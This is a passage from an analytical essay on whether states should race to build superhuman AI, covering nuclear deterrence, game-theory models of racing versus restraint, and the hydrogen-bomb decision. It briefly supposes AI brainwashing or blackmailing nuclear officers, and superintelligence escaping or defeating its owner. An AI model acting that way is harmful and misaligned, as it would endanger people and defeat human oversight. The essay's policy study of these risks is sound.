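|---|---|---|
| First strike on the weapons | Analysis of sensor data to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads | Decoys, unpredictable movement, weapons hidden in advance at sea or in the enemy's own country |
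| Cyber attack on command systems | Fast discovery of weaknesses in networks | Strict separation from outside networks, encryption combined with random codes on paper |
| Missile defence | Better tracking and interception | Missiles that change course unpredictably, decoys, underwater drones, smuggled bombs |

A first strike is very hard because the attacker has to destroy nearly everything at once. If a country has 100 hidden weapons and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is only about 37%. Raising that to 90% would take a 99.9% chance against each weapon. Nobody could test such an attack beforehand, so Fearon doubts that even a superhuman AI could give a country's leaders a trustworthy estimate of success. Missile defence is also limited because missiles are only one way to deliver a bomb. Worries about American missile defence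 seem to have contributed to Russia's work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances on its own.

Cyber attack is the most likely exception. Fearon expects any damage to command systems to be temporary, so the attacker would then have to attack physically or overthrow the government. But he concedes that an AI that could disable the enemy's systems and find every intrusion in its owner's could greatly help conventional forces, at least in the short run. He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the officers in charge of nuclear weapons, though he notes that other problems might then be more serious than nuclear weapons.

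The defender's countermeasures may also come too late. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that work on the US Navy's first Columbia-class submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. If AI compressed a century of weapons research into a decade, as Aschenbrenner thinks it might, new submarines could be obsolete before they were ready. The attacker would face delays too, since it would have to build many sensors and interceptors. Some of Fearon's countermeasures, such as decoys and paper codes, are much quicker to produce than submarines. The defender would have the least time to respond to a purely software attack.

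Rendall and colleagues have a more basic objection. They compare people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. They also object that Fearon seems to discount superintelligence because it is hard to conceive of. They are right that being hard to conceive of doesn't make a threat improbable, but that is no reason to expect deterrence to fail. Fearon's argument is strong for AI somewhat more capable than people, but much weaker for AI that is far more capable.

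Even if deterrence survives, it may become less stable. Fearon accepts that states would race to restore any lost ability to retaliate, and that this could be dangerous as well as costly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that governments afraid of losing their weapons might keep them ready to launch at shorter notice and act on less certain warnings of attack. A weaker state might even automate the decision to fire, and Rendall and colleagues see a precedent in the Soviet "dead hand" system. A nuclear war started this way would harm both sides, whichever had the better AI.

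### How far ahead the leader would have to be

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give further reasons to doubt that the first state to build superhuman AI would dominate the rest. They picture AI progress as a series of levels, where an AI at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over rivals at level 29. The leader would also need time to turn better AI into better weapons. They cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who think AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly, based on the evidence of earlier general-purpose technologies. If military strength depends mainly on large numbers of weapons such as drones, slow progress in robotics could hold the leader back.

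Rivals could catch up by stealing the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale, where level 5 can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. In 2025 most estimates put AI companies at level 2 or 3, and the companies were very unlikely to reach level 4 or 5 within a few months.

An intelligence explosion might give one state a large lead before rivals could respond. If AI research ran ten times faster, the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed American ones on average would amount to almost six years of progress at today's pace. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a state has a decisive advantage only while someone in it controls the AI, and that such control would be especially hard to keep during an explosion. Their argument makes a large lead less likely to benefit the state that has it, but no less likely to occur.

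They conclude only that a decisive advantage is less likely than supporters of a race assume. Even if the advantage were smaller, a state's own AI would still be better for it than a rival's. If a safe win were worth +5 instead of +20, and a rival's safe win −5 instead of −20, the state's own AI would be worth −26.5 and its rival's −33.5. The gap would shrink from 28 points to 7.

### Whether speed could steady relations

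The political scientist Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection as Fearon, argues that moving faster toward AGI could make both sides safer. She thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when neither government knows how capable the other's systems are or how it intends to use them. Software on a private cluster of chips is harder for a rival to assess than missiles, which can be counted. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Developing AGI quickly and openly would shorten the dangerous period. Governments could then use AGI to simulate a crisis and see, for example, how a blockade might affect the other side's domestic politics.

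This requires openness as well as speed. Kreps assumes that governments can observe signs of progress, such as how much computing power a laboratory uses and how its models perform on tests. But she admits that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it discloses these signs while its rival hides them. A race gives both sides more reason to hide them.

Kreps also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher with a chapter in the same collection, expected AI to do almost all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If Brundage is closer to the truth, the uncertain period will be short, and states would gain less by hurrying. Even if Kreps is right, a steadier relationship would benefit both states, so that benefit gives neither a strong reason to prefer its own AI.

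### Harms that fall on both sides

Loss of control would harm the builder and its rival alike. If the risk is the same whoever builds, a higher risk lowers the value of both outcomes but leaves their order unchanged, so it does not overturn the comparison premise. When the risk in the illustration rises from 30% to 60%, the value of the state's own AI falls from −16 to −52 and the value of its rival's from −44 to −68. At 90%, the values are −88 and −92. Who wins matters less as the risk rises. A high shared risk gives the state a strong reason to want neither system, but it would still slightly prefer its own to its rival's.

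Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes a similar point with a formal model of two players deciding when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy gets the prize, minus its costs, and the second gets almost nothing. Both bear the same expected harm from a catastrophe. Competition pushes deployment earlier until going first is worth no more than going second. The expected harm cancels out of that comparison, so making the catastrophe ten times worse doesn't delay deployment. It only widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the set of conditions in which players deploy although they expect to be worse off for it.

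Fearon's greatest worry about AGI is also mostly a shared harm. He expects AGI to help individuals and small groups make biological and chemical weapons, which they could use against any country. By contrast, a harm that falls mainly on the builder, such as a coup, could make a state's own AI worse for it than a rival's. Katzke and Futerman point out that an AI able to overpower foreign armies would also make a coup much easier, because it would give the few people who controlled it an advantage over the rest of their country.

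If this risk led Americans to value a safe American win at 0 instead of +20, their own AI would be worth −30, which is still better than −44. If both sides were equally likely to lose control, Americans would prefer the rival's AI only if they thought a safe win for their own side would be worse than a safe win for the rival. The officials who decide whether to build may not think so, especially if they expect to be in control themselves.

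### Differences in care

The comparison premise fails more easily when one side is more careful than the other. Suppose haste raises a state's own risk of losing control to 50%, while an unhurried rival has a 20% risk. The state's own AI is then worth −40 and its rival's −36, so the state should prefer the rival's.

The required difference depends on what is at stake. The table gives the highest risk a state can accept from its own AI and still prefer it to the rival's. Each column after the second changes only the values named in its heading.

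| Rival's risk | Values in the illustration | A safe win worth +5, a rival's −5 | Loss of control worth −1,000 | A rival's safe win worth −100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | 14% | 9% | any |
| 20% | 47% | 28% | 23% | any |
| 40% | 60% | 46% | 42% | any |

The size of the catastrophe cancels out when the two states' risks are equal, but it matters a great deal when they differ. If a state values loss of control at −1,000 and its rival runs a 20% risk, it should prefer the rival's AI once its own risk passes about 23%. Doubts about decisive strategic advantage have a similar effect, because a state with less to lose from a rival's win can give more weight to safety.

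In the last column, defeat is as bad as loss of control, so no amount of carelessness in building one's own AI makes the rival's preferable. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might reason this way, as people did in the Cold War when they said "Better dead than Red". Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who took the opposite view when considering whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk the end of mankind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also suggest that human extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's dominance. Much of the disagreement about racing may depend on this judgement, which evidence about AI cannot settle.

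There is some evidence that competition makes developers less careful. Brundage reported in 2025 that outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He accepted that companies might have become better at testing, but thought competition explained part of the change. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it.

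A rival with nobody to race against would have less reason to hurry, so it might be safer to let the rival build. But the rival might be careless anyway. Rendall and colleagues warn that those who neglect safety may reach superintelligence first, since it is faster and easier to build without regard for safety.

A state can also build without hurrying. If it matched its rival's risk of 20%, its own AI would be worth −4 and its rival's −36. Differences in how carefully states build are therefore mainly a reason not to rush. They are a reason to leave the technology to a rival only if the state can't build carefully itself. Aschenbrenner hoped that the United States would use part of its lead to work on safety, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration cares enough to do so.

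The state also has a reason to make its rival more careful. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state gains when a rival loses control of its AI, so each has an incentive to share what it learns about alignment. In the illustration, cutting the rival's risk of losing control from 30% to 10% raises the value of the rival's AI to the state from −44 to −28. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

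### Whether the reasons for racing defeat themselves

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are also reasons against one. They grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. In their view, the first assumption implies that loss of control would be more dangerous, because a machine able to defeat the armies of superpowers could also defeat its owner's. It also makes loss of control more likely, because a decisive lead requires a sudden leap in ability, after which methods that controlled weaker systems may fail. Competition adds to the danger by drawing people and money away from research on control.

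Most of these considerations don't undermine the premise that a rival's superhuman AI is worse than one's own. A sudden leap in AI capabilities would be as dangerous in China as in the United States, so it makes both outcomes worse. Only the effect of competition could make one side's AI riskier than the other's.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state builds superintelligence despite the danger. The United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds, and that China has a 20% chance of building superintelligence if the United States doesn't. They treat Chinese dominance and loss of control as equally bad, so the United States builds, because a 10% chance of the worst outcome is better than 20%. If China's chance were 5%, the United States would do better not to build. Either way, both countries would prefer that neither built.

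Katzke and Futerman's assumptions may not hold. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive, superintelligence would not bring a decisive military advantage, and the main reason for racing would disappear. The danger would shrink too, but perhaps not by as much, since an AI might do terrible damage without being able to defeat a superpower's army. Katzke and Futerman also take no position on how likely loss of control is. A government could agree that a sudden leap multiplies the risk by ten and still think the risk rises only from 0.1% to 1%.

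Governments are not always well informed or consistent. Trump has said both that whoever wins AI wins and that machines will not take over the world. Katzke and Futerman would reply that if an AI is powerful enough to decide the contest between nations, its owner should fear losing control of it. They may be right, but a president can still hold both beliefs and act on them.

### Promises to share

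A state would have less reason to fear a rival's AI if it expected to share in the benefits. Rivals could promise each other that whoever built superhuman AI first would share the resulting wealth or leave the others in charge of their own affairs, as Aschenbrenner wants the United States to offer China. Tan considers windfall clauses, under which the winner gives the others part of its gains. If that part is large enough, the suicide region disappears, because coming second is no longer so much worse than coming first.

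Suppose the two states in the illustration agreed to share, so that a safe win was worth +15 to the winner and +5 to the loser. If both ran a 30% risk of losing control, a state's own AI would be worth −19.5 to it and its rival's −26.5. But if the rival were modestly more careful, the rival's AI could become the better option. With the rival's risk at 20%, the state should prefer the rival's AI once the state's own risk passed 27%, compared with 47% without sharing.

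But the winner would have to keep its promise when nobody could force it to. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could keep everything, and its rivals know this in advance. A larger advantage makes the promise more important to the loser but also less reliable. A leader who broke a public pledge would lose some credibility, but that loss is small compared with the gain from dominating the world. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change their incentives when survival is at stake.

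Doubt reduces the value of such an agreement. If the state thought its rival had only an even chance of keeping its word, the rival's AI would be worth about −35 to it, halfway back to the original −44. The people who made the promise might also no longer be in charge. A small group that used the AI to seize power at home would have little reason to honour the previous government's agreements. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI itself might let countries make binding commitments, but the states would need to trust each other before either had it.

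A state can also make losing less harmful without trusting anyone. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, regardless of how AGI develops. If this raised the value of a rival's safe win from −20 to −5, the rival's AI would be worth −33.5 instead of −44. But these defences are meant for an AI under a rival's control and might do little against an uncontrolled one.

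## Game models of the choice between racing and restraint

One government can consider alone whether a rival's superhuman AI would be worse than its own. But both governments have to choose between racing and restraint, and the best choice for each may depend on what it expects the other to do. Game theory is the mathematical study of such choices.

People who say that no state will hold back usually assume a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. If both governments think the technology is dangerous enough, they are instead in a coordination game, in which each would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same.

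### The security dilemma

Both games can arise from the security dilemma, of which the US–China commission's proposal for a national AGI project was an example. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained the dilemma by comparing states with householders. Householders can put bars on their windows without threatening their neighbours. But states have no authority above them to protect them from one another, and the precautions they take often threaten other states. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that could do this could also raid coasts and cut off other countries' trade. Before the First World War, British leaders saw the new German fleet as a threat to Britain and often overlooked that the British fleet already threatened German trade and colonies.

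AI fits this pattern well. A model that can find weaknesses in a country's own networks can also find them in a rival's, and outsiders can't easily tell which use its makers intend.

Jervis thought the strongest driver of the dilemma was the harm a state would suffer if it held back and its rival did not. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see. When Americans argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviets were first. The debate over whether superhuman AI would bring a decisive strategic advantage is largely about the same question, whether a state could survive its rival developing the technology first.

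Jervis also found a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. According to the memorandum, Britain would be much worse off if only Russia built one. If both did, Britain would have wasted money but be no less safe. The memorandum therefore favoured building. Jervis thought the analysis was strongly biased because it left out the possibility that neither country would build. Michael Kuiken's defence of the commission's proposal also leaves out mutual restraint.

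### A dilemma or a coordination problem

The values in the earlier illustration are enough to produce both games. A safe win is worth 20 to a state, a rival's safe win −20, loss of control −100, and a world without superhuman AI 0. Suppose two states choose at the same time whether to build, and each is equally likely to be first if both do. With a 10% risk of losing control, the payoffs are as follows, with the first state's payoff given first:

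| 10% risk | Second state holds back | Second state builds |
|---|---|---|
| First state holds back | 0, 0 | −28, 8 |
| First state builds | 8, −28 | −10, −10 |

If the second state holds back, the first gets 8 from building and 0 from holding back. If the second state builds, the first gets −10 from building and −28 from holding back. The second state faces the same payoffs, so building is better for each state whatever the other does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both build and get −10, though both would have preferred the 0 they would get if both held back. A promise to hold back would be worth little, because each side would gain by breaking it even if it were certain the other would keep its word.

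With a 30% risk the game changes:

| 30% risk | Second state holds back | Second state builds |
|---|---|---|
| First state holds back | 0, 0 | −44, −16 |
| First state builds | −16, −44 | −30, −30 |

In a coordination game called the stag hunt, a state does better to hold back if its rival holds back, and to build advanced AI if its rival builds it. The game has two stable outcomes (Nash equilibria), one where both states hold back and one where both build. In either, neither state can gain by changing its choice alone. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, while any of them can leave to chase a rabbit.

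According to Jervis, states in a prisoner's dilemma have both offensive and defensive reasons to break an agreement, while states in a stag hunt have only defensive ones. A government in a prisoner's dilemma would therefore build superhuman AI even if it could see that its rival had stopped, but in a stag hunt it would build only for fear that its rival was doing so.

Katzke and Futerman had already argued in 2024 that a race to superintelligence is a problem of trust and not a prisoner's dilemma. In August 2026 a philosophy teacher gave a simple formula for the point where one game turns into the other, in a post on the forum LessWrong called *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. Let *W* be the value of winning safely, *D* the (negative) value of "doom", meaning loss of control, and *q* its probability. If the rival holds back, building brings *W* with probability 1 − *q* and *D* with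 probability *q*, while holding back brings 0. The two are equal when

*q* = *W* / (*W* + |*D*|).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below this probability and a stag hunt above it. The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. In the illustration doom is five times as bad, which gives the earlier threshold of about 17%.

The post was partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued that AGI is unlike nuclear weapons because making it and "firing" it are the same act. Ash thought deterrence would fail unless the probability of doom was well above 50%, because a country couldn't retaliate once its rival had switched on a well-aligned AGI. But in a stag hunt, a state holds back because it expects its own system to harm it, not because it fears retaliation. Ash's figure would be right only for someone who thought the harm from doom was no greater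 than the benefit of winning.

The value of losing to a rival doesn't appear in the formula, so it can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, however terrible losing would be. Joint restraint can therefore remain stable even if a rival's AI would be much worse than one's own (the comparison premise).

How much a state needs to trust its rival depends on how bad losing would be. The next table gives the highest chance of the rival building at which holding back is still the state's better choice. In the last column, defeat is as bad as loss of control.

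| Risk of losing control | Rival's safe win worth −20 | Rival's safe win worth −100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | none |
| 20% | 20% | 8% |
| 30% | 53% | 28% |
| 50% | 80% | 57% |

Just above the level of risk at which the game becomes a stag hunt, it is hardly easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma. At a 20% risk, a government that considers losing the race as bad as catastrophe would have to be at least 92% confident that its rival would hold back. The post acknowledges that verification and assurance are the hard part, but also says that a treaty would not strictly need enforcement once each side was sure of the other. That may be true when they sign, but Jervis pointed out that leaders can't bind their successors, and a successor who thought the risk was 10% would again face the prisoner's dilemma in the first table.

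The formula also depends on how much leaders want to win. One commenter on the post observed that a person in power might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. Such a person could value winning nearly as much as they feared doom, which would push the switch towards 50%. If the gain from winning exceeds the loss from losing, both sides prefer a race to having no superhuman AI when the risk is low enough, so they would have no reason to negotiate a halt. In the illustration, this happens at risks below about 5% if a rival's safe win is changed from −20 to −10.

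### Choosing how carefully to build

Most models of AI races are instead about how many precautions the competitors will take. This work began with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner then avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level.

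The teams' "enmity", *e*, is how much they mind losing. At 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, the risk of disaster with *n* teams is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if that number is negative. With *µ* = 1 and full enmity, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity in the two-team case reduces the risk to zero.

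*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, models a race between two countries. Each follows either a baseline strategy or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The country that gets AGI first receives a benefit *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit, *B*. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other country's chance falls to *x*, below one half. If either accelerates, the added danger reduces both countries' payoffs by *c*.

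With *x* = 0.3, *A* = 10 and *B* = 2, a country can expect the following:

| | Rival follows baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country follows baseline | 6 | 4.4 − *c* |
| Country accelerates | 7.6 − *c* | 6 − *c* |

Accelerating against a careful rival raises the country's expected prize from 6 to 7.6, so it is worthwhile if *c* is below 1.6. The general condition is

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

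The first bracket is how much acceleration improves a country's chance of being first, and the second is how much being first matters. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the condition holds. When *c* is larger, it is a coordination game in which both countries do best if both are careful.

Accelerating is the better reply to a rival that accelerates, because 6 − *c* is more than 4.4 − *c* whatever *c* is. This follows from the assumption that both countries lose the whole of *c* once either accelerates, even if the careful country gets AGI first, so a country adds no danger by accelerating too. If they lost *c* only when an accelerating country got AGI first, then with the same numbers a country would do better to stay careful against a careful rival once *c* passed about 2.3, and against any rival once it passed about 5.3.

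In Roussel and colleagues' model, the risk depends on the winner's precautions. States either race, with a safety level *s* of 0.85 (a 15% risk of catastrophe if they win), or pause and take full precautions. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If there is a catastrophe, both sides lose *C*. The variable *σ* represents technological uncertainty. A slight edge in capability or haste nearly decides the race when *σ* is small, but the result is closer to chance when *σ* is large.

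When *W* = 1, a safe loss is worth nothing. If two equally capable states with *σ* = 0.1 both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning to about 82%, but a win now carries the 15% risk of catastrophe, so its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). Once *C* passes about 1.6, this is less than 0.5 and a joint pause is stable. Once *C* passes about 8.9, pausing is the best choice even against a rival that races, because the careful state might still win and prevent the catastrophe.

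If the winner's advantage falls to 0.7, these thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling *σ* instead lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because rushing then adds less to the chance of winning.

Roussel and colleagues use the thresholds to divide the possibilities into four "worlds". In Preemption, only a race is stable. In Trust, a race and a joint pause are both stable. In Safe Harmony, only a joint pause is. Subversion can arise when one state is well ahead. The leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, but the laggard races because haste is its best chance. Their formulas put the boundaries at these values of *C*, with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1:

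| Leader's chance of winning if both choose alike | Preemption | Subversion | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.6 | none | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | none | 2.8 to 4.3 | above 4.3 |
| 88% | below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | none | above 3.6 |

A clear lead can remove the problem of trust. In the last row, a laggard that fears catastrophe enough doesn't need to wonder whether the leader will pause, because pausing is the leader's best choice anyway. The drawback is that the leader can end up pausing while its rival carries on, which never happens between equal rivals in this model.

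### Being careful without holding back

In the RAND model, exactly one country always develops AGI, so no outcome represents a world without it. Even the country that comes second receives a positive benefit. Abraham and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean an agreement to develop AGI at the slower, safer pace.

The pause in Roussel and colleagues' model is likewise only a slower route to superintelligence. They describe *σ* partly as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas the two states' chances of winning always add up to 100%. These two models can show when states would build carefully, but not when they would forgo superhuman AI. Of the three recent models, only the LessWrong post's has an outcome in which nobody builds.

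Suppose one assumption in Roussel and colleagues' model is changed so that a pause means building nothing, and a state that breaks a joint pause is certain to win. That state then expects 0.85 − 0.15*C* from racing, and is tempted to race if it values a world without superintelligence less than that. If it values such a world at 0.5, halfway between a safe win and a safe loss, joint restraint is stable once *C* passes about 2.3, compared with 1.6 for a careful race. If it values such a world no more than a safe loss, the threshold is about 5.7. A government that expected new medicines and economic growth even from a rival's safe system might value a world without superintelligence less than a safe loss. It may therefore fear catastrophe enough to accept safety rules but not enough to give up the technology.

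### Choices made over time

Governments can revisit their choice over time. In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let both countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. The probability that it does not arrive in a given round is *p*. In one possible arrangement, which game theorists call a grim trigger, both countries are careful until either accelerates, and then both accelerate in every later round.

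Suppose that, until AGI arrives, the countries earn the same from ordinary AI whether or not they accelerate. A country that accelerates then gains an advantage for only one round but risks a permanent race. In the worked case, being careful is the better choice when *c* exceeds 1.6 × (1 − *p*). If *p* is 0.9, so that AGI takes ten rounds on average, the threshold falls from 1.6 to 0.16. If *p* is 0.5, it is 0.8. An agreement of this kind therefore becomes harder to keep as AGI seems closer.

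Earnings along the way can also make restraint harder. If countries stick to one strategy throughout and a country that accelerates alone earns just 0.1 more per round, the threshold at *p* = 0.9 rises from 1.6 to 2.5. Including such earnings probably brings the model closer to how the AI industry works.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold rises steadily as safety research advances, and the firms risk a shared disaster when the more capable firm gets ahead of the threshold. At low levels of risk, only racing is an equilibrium. At middling levels, racing and pacing (keeping roughly in step with safety) are both equilibria, and at high levels only pacing is. This order matches Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony for equal rivals, though the two models are quite different. Fudenberg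 and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but pacing, too, means building advanced AI rather than forgoing it.

Fudenberg and Koh also found that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest systems for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that information makes races more dangerous. In their example with two teams, full enmity and *µ* = 1, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, whether each team learns only its own capability or everyone's. Their teams choose only once, so they can use information to judge when cutting corners would benefit them, but not to punish a rival for doing so. Governments that had agreed to hold back could respond to a breach, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is the better guide to an agreement.

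If countries can respond to cheating, restraint can be stable even in a prisoner's dilemma. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives each of two countries a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other fails to respond, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Both race without monitoring. If a country can monitor its rival and catches it cheating in time, it restarts its own programme because 1.0 is better than 0.6. The rival then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. A 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to make cheating no better than complying.

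That figure is surprisingly low, and some governments would not accept it because 68% of attempts to cheat would still succeed. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and had no evidence to guide some of the values behind them. Gan's main finding is that such an agreement weakens with time. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a follower that cheats at the start needs 12 months to catch up with the leader, but one that cheats two years later needs less than six. Deterring cheating therefore requires more monitoring as the pause goes on. In the main example, the required monitoring becomes too expensive for the agreement to be worthwhile after about 19 months, or after about 32 months if monitoring costs half as much. Even after both countries sign, it remains an equilibrium for both to race, so monitoring makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

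### Why a race usually remains stable

In most of these models, a state that expects its rival to race does best to race too. The argument that no state will hold back relies in large part on this result, which depends on how much danger a second state adds by also building advanced AI.

In the LessWrong post's model, the first superintelligence defeats or prevents all later ones, so only one system can cause doom and a state that joins a race doesn't raise the risk. If instead both systems come into use and each has an independent 30% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 51%. In the illustration, if the rival builds, building is then worth −51 and holding back is worth −44. Holding back is the better choice whatever the rival does, as it is at any risk above 20%.

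The assumption of independence favours restraint. Two laboratories using similar methods would probably fail for similar reasons, so the second system might add much less than another 30%. But restraint is still better if the second system raises the total danger from 30% to more than 44%. A government deciding whether to match a rival's programme should ask whether its own programme would replace the danger from the rival's or add to it, because the usual two-by-two table does not show which.

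### Two governments with the same beliefs

All three recent models assume that both states see the same risk. If one government thinks the risk of losing control is 30% and the other thinks it is 10%, the second will build whatever the first does. The first knows this and does better to build too, since by its own estimate its payoff is then −30 instead of −44, so the less worried government decides the outcome. Trump has dismissed the danger, so the 10% table may be closer to the American position under him, in which case fear in Beijing would not be enough to change the outcome.

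Agreement about the risk may not help if neither government knows they agree. Two governments that both privately put the risk at 30%, but each believe the other puts it at 10%, will also race. Abraham and colleagues therefore think cooperation requires both common knowledge of the danger and ways for each side to check what the other does. For this reason, a joint statement about loss of control could have some strategic value if each side had grounds to think the other meant it.

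The models also treat each state as a single player. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide the pace of development, but an American president who wanted to hold back would have to restrain private companies before offering China anything.

Adding players usually makes restraint harder. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more developers shifts its resources towards speed. Trust also becomes harder to sustain. At a 20% risk in the illustration, a state can tolerate up to a 20% chance that a rival builds. A single rival that is 90% likely to hold back is within that limit. With three such rivals acting independently, the chance that at least one builds rises to 27%, and the state would probably do better to build too.

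Governments can do more than race or hold back. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as able to sabotage each other's progress. When the game is played only once, mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome, although cooperation would bring both countries the most economic growth. The prospect of a sudden breakthrough or a pre-emptive strike makes the competition worse. Root finds that conditions for cooperation could emerge when the model includes existential risks that build up over time.

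## Earlier cases of states giving up or limiting powerful weapons

Theoretical models can show when restraint would be stable, but not whether governments achieve it. The Cold War provides some evidence, because the United States and the Soviet Union repeatedly had to choose between racing and holding back. Both built the hydrogen bomb, and they failed to agree on international control of atomic energy. They did agree to ban biological weapons, but the Soviet Union kept making them in secret. They also agreed to limit missile defences, and those limits lasted thirty years.

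### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. In early October Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the US Atomic Energy Commission, urged his colleagues to respond with a crash programme to build the "Super", or hydrogen bomb, which nobody yet knew how to make. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb, which splits heavy atoms, to set off fusion in light ones, and can be hundreds of times more powerful.

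The commission consulted its scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported on 30 October that no member would endorse the project. In the same report, the advisers asked for more work on atomic bombs for battlefield use, so they did not object to nuclear weapons as such. They gave the Super a better than even chance of working within five years. But they believed it would destroy such a large area that using it would kill vast numbers of civilians, and they knew of no peaceful use for it.

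They also answered the argument from rivalry. Six of the eight members present wrote that the Soviet Union might not manage to build a hydrogen bomb within a decade, and that an American programme would not deter it from trying. If the Soviet Union did build one and use it, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs as with hydrogen bombs. They therefore thought the United States would lose little by holding back, even if the Soviet Union went ahead.

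The six wanted an unconditional promise not to build the weapon. The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, proposed inviting other nations to join a pledge. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors because no country could be sure of a design without testing it, and the United States would very probably detect a test from outside that country.

McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reconstructed what happened next in The New York Review of Books in 1982. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Truman that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have a hydrogen bomb if the United States had none, and that an American decision not to develop one would not stop others. These arguments are nearly the same as the comparison and replacement premises in the version Chalmers heard at West Point and published sixty years later.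 On 31 January 1950 Truman met three senior advisers for seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could do it, and they all nodded. "In that case," he said, "we have no choice." That day he wrote to the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, ordering an assessment of whether the weapon was feasible. A secret order for an all-out effort followed in March.

Truman's advisers were right about the Soviet Union. *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* (1996), by the Russian physicist Goncharov, reports that Soviet scientists were studying the hydrogen bomb by the end of 1945, helped by intelligence about American research. In March 1948 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, gave a Soviet agent a detailed description of an American design. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* explains that Soviet leaders took this as proof of an intensive American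 effort, although the Americans were doing little more than theoretical studies. On 10 June 1948 the Soviet government ordered work on a hydrogen bomb, more than a year and a half before Truman's decision.

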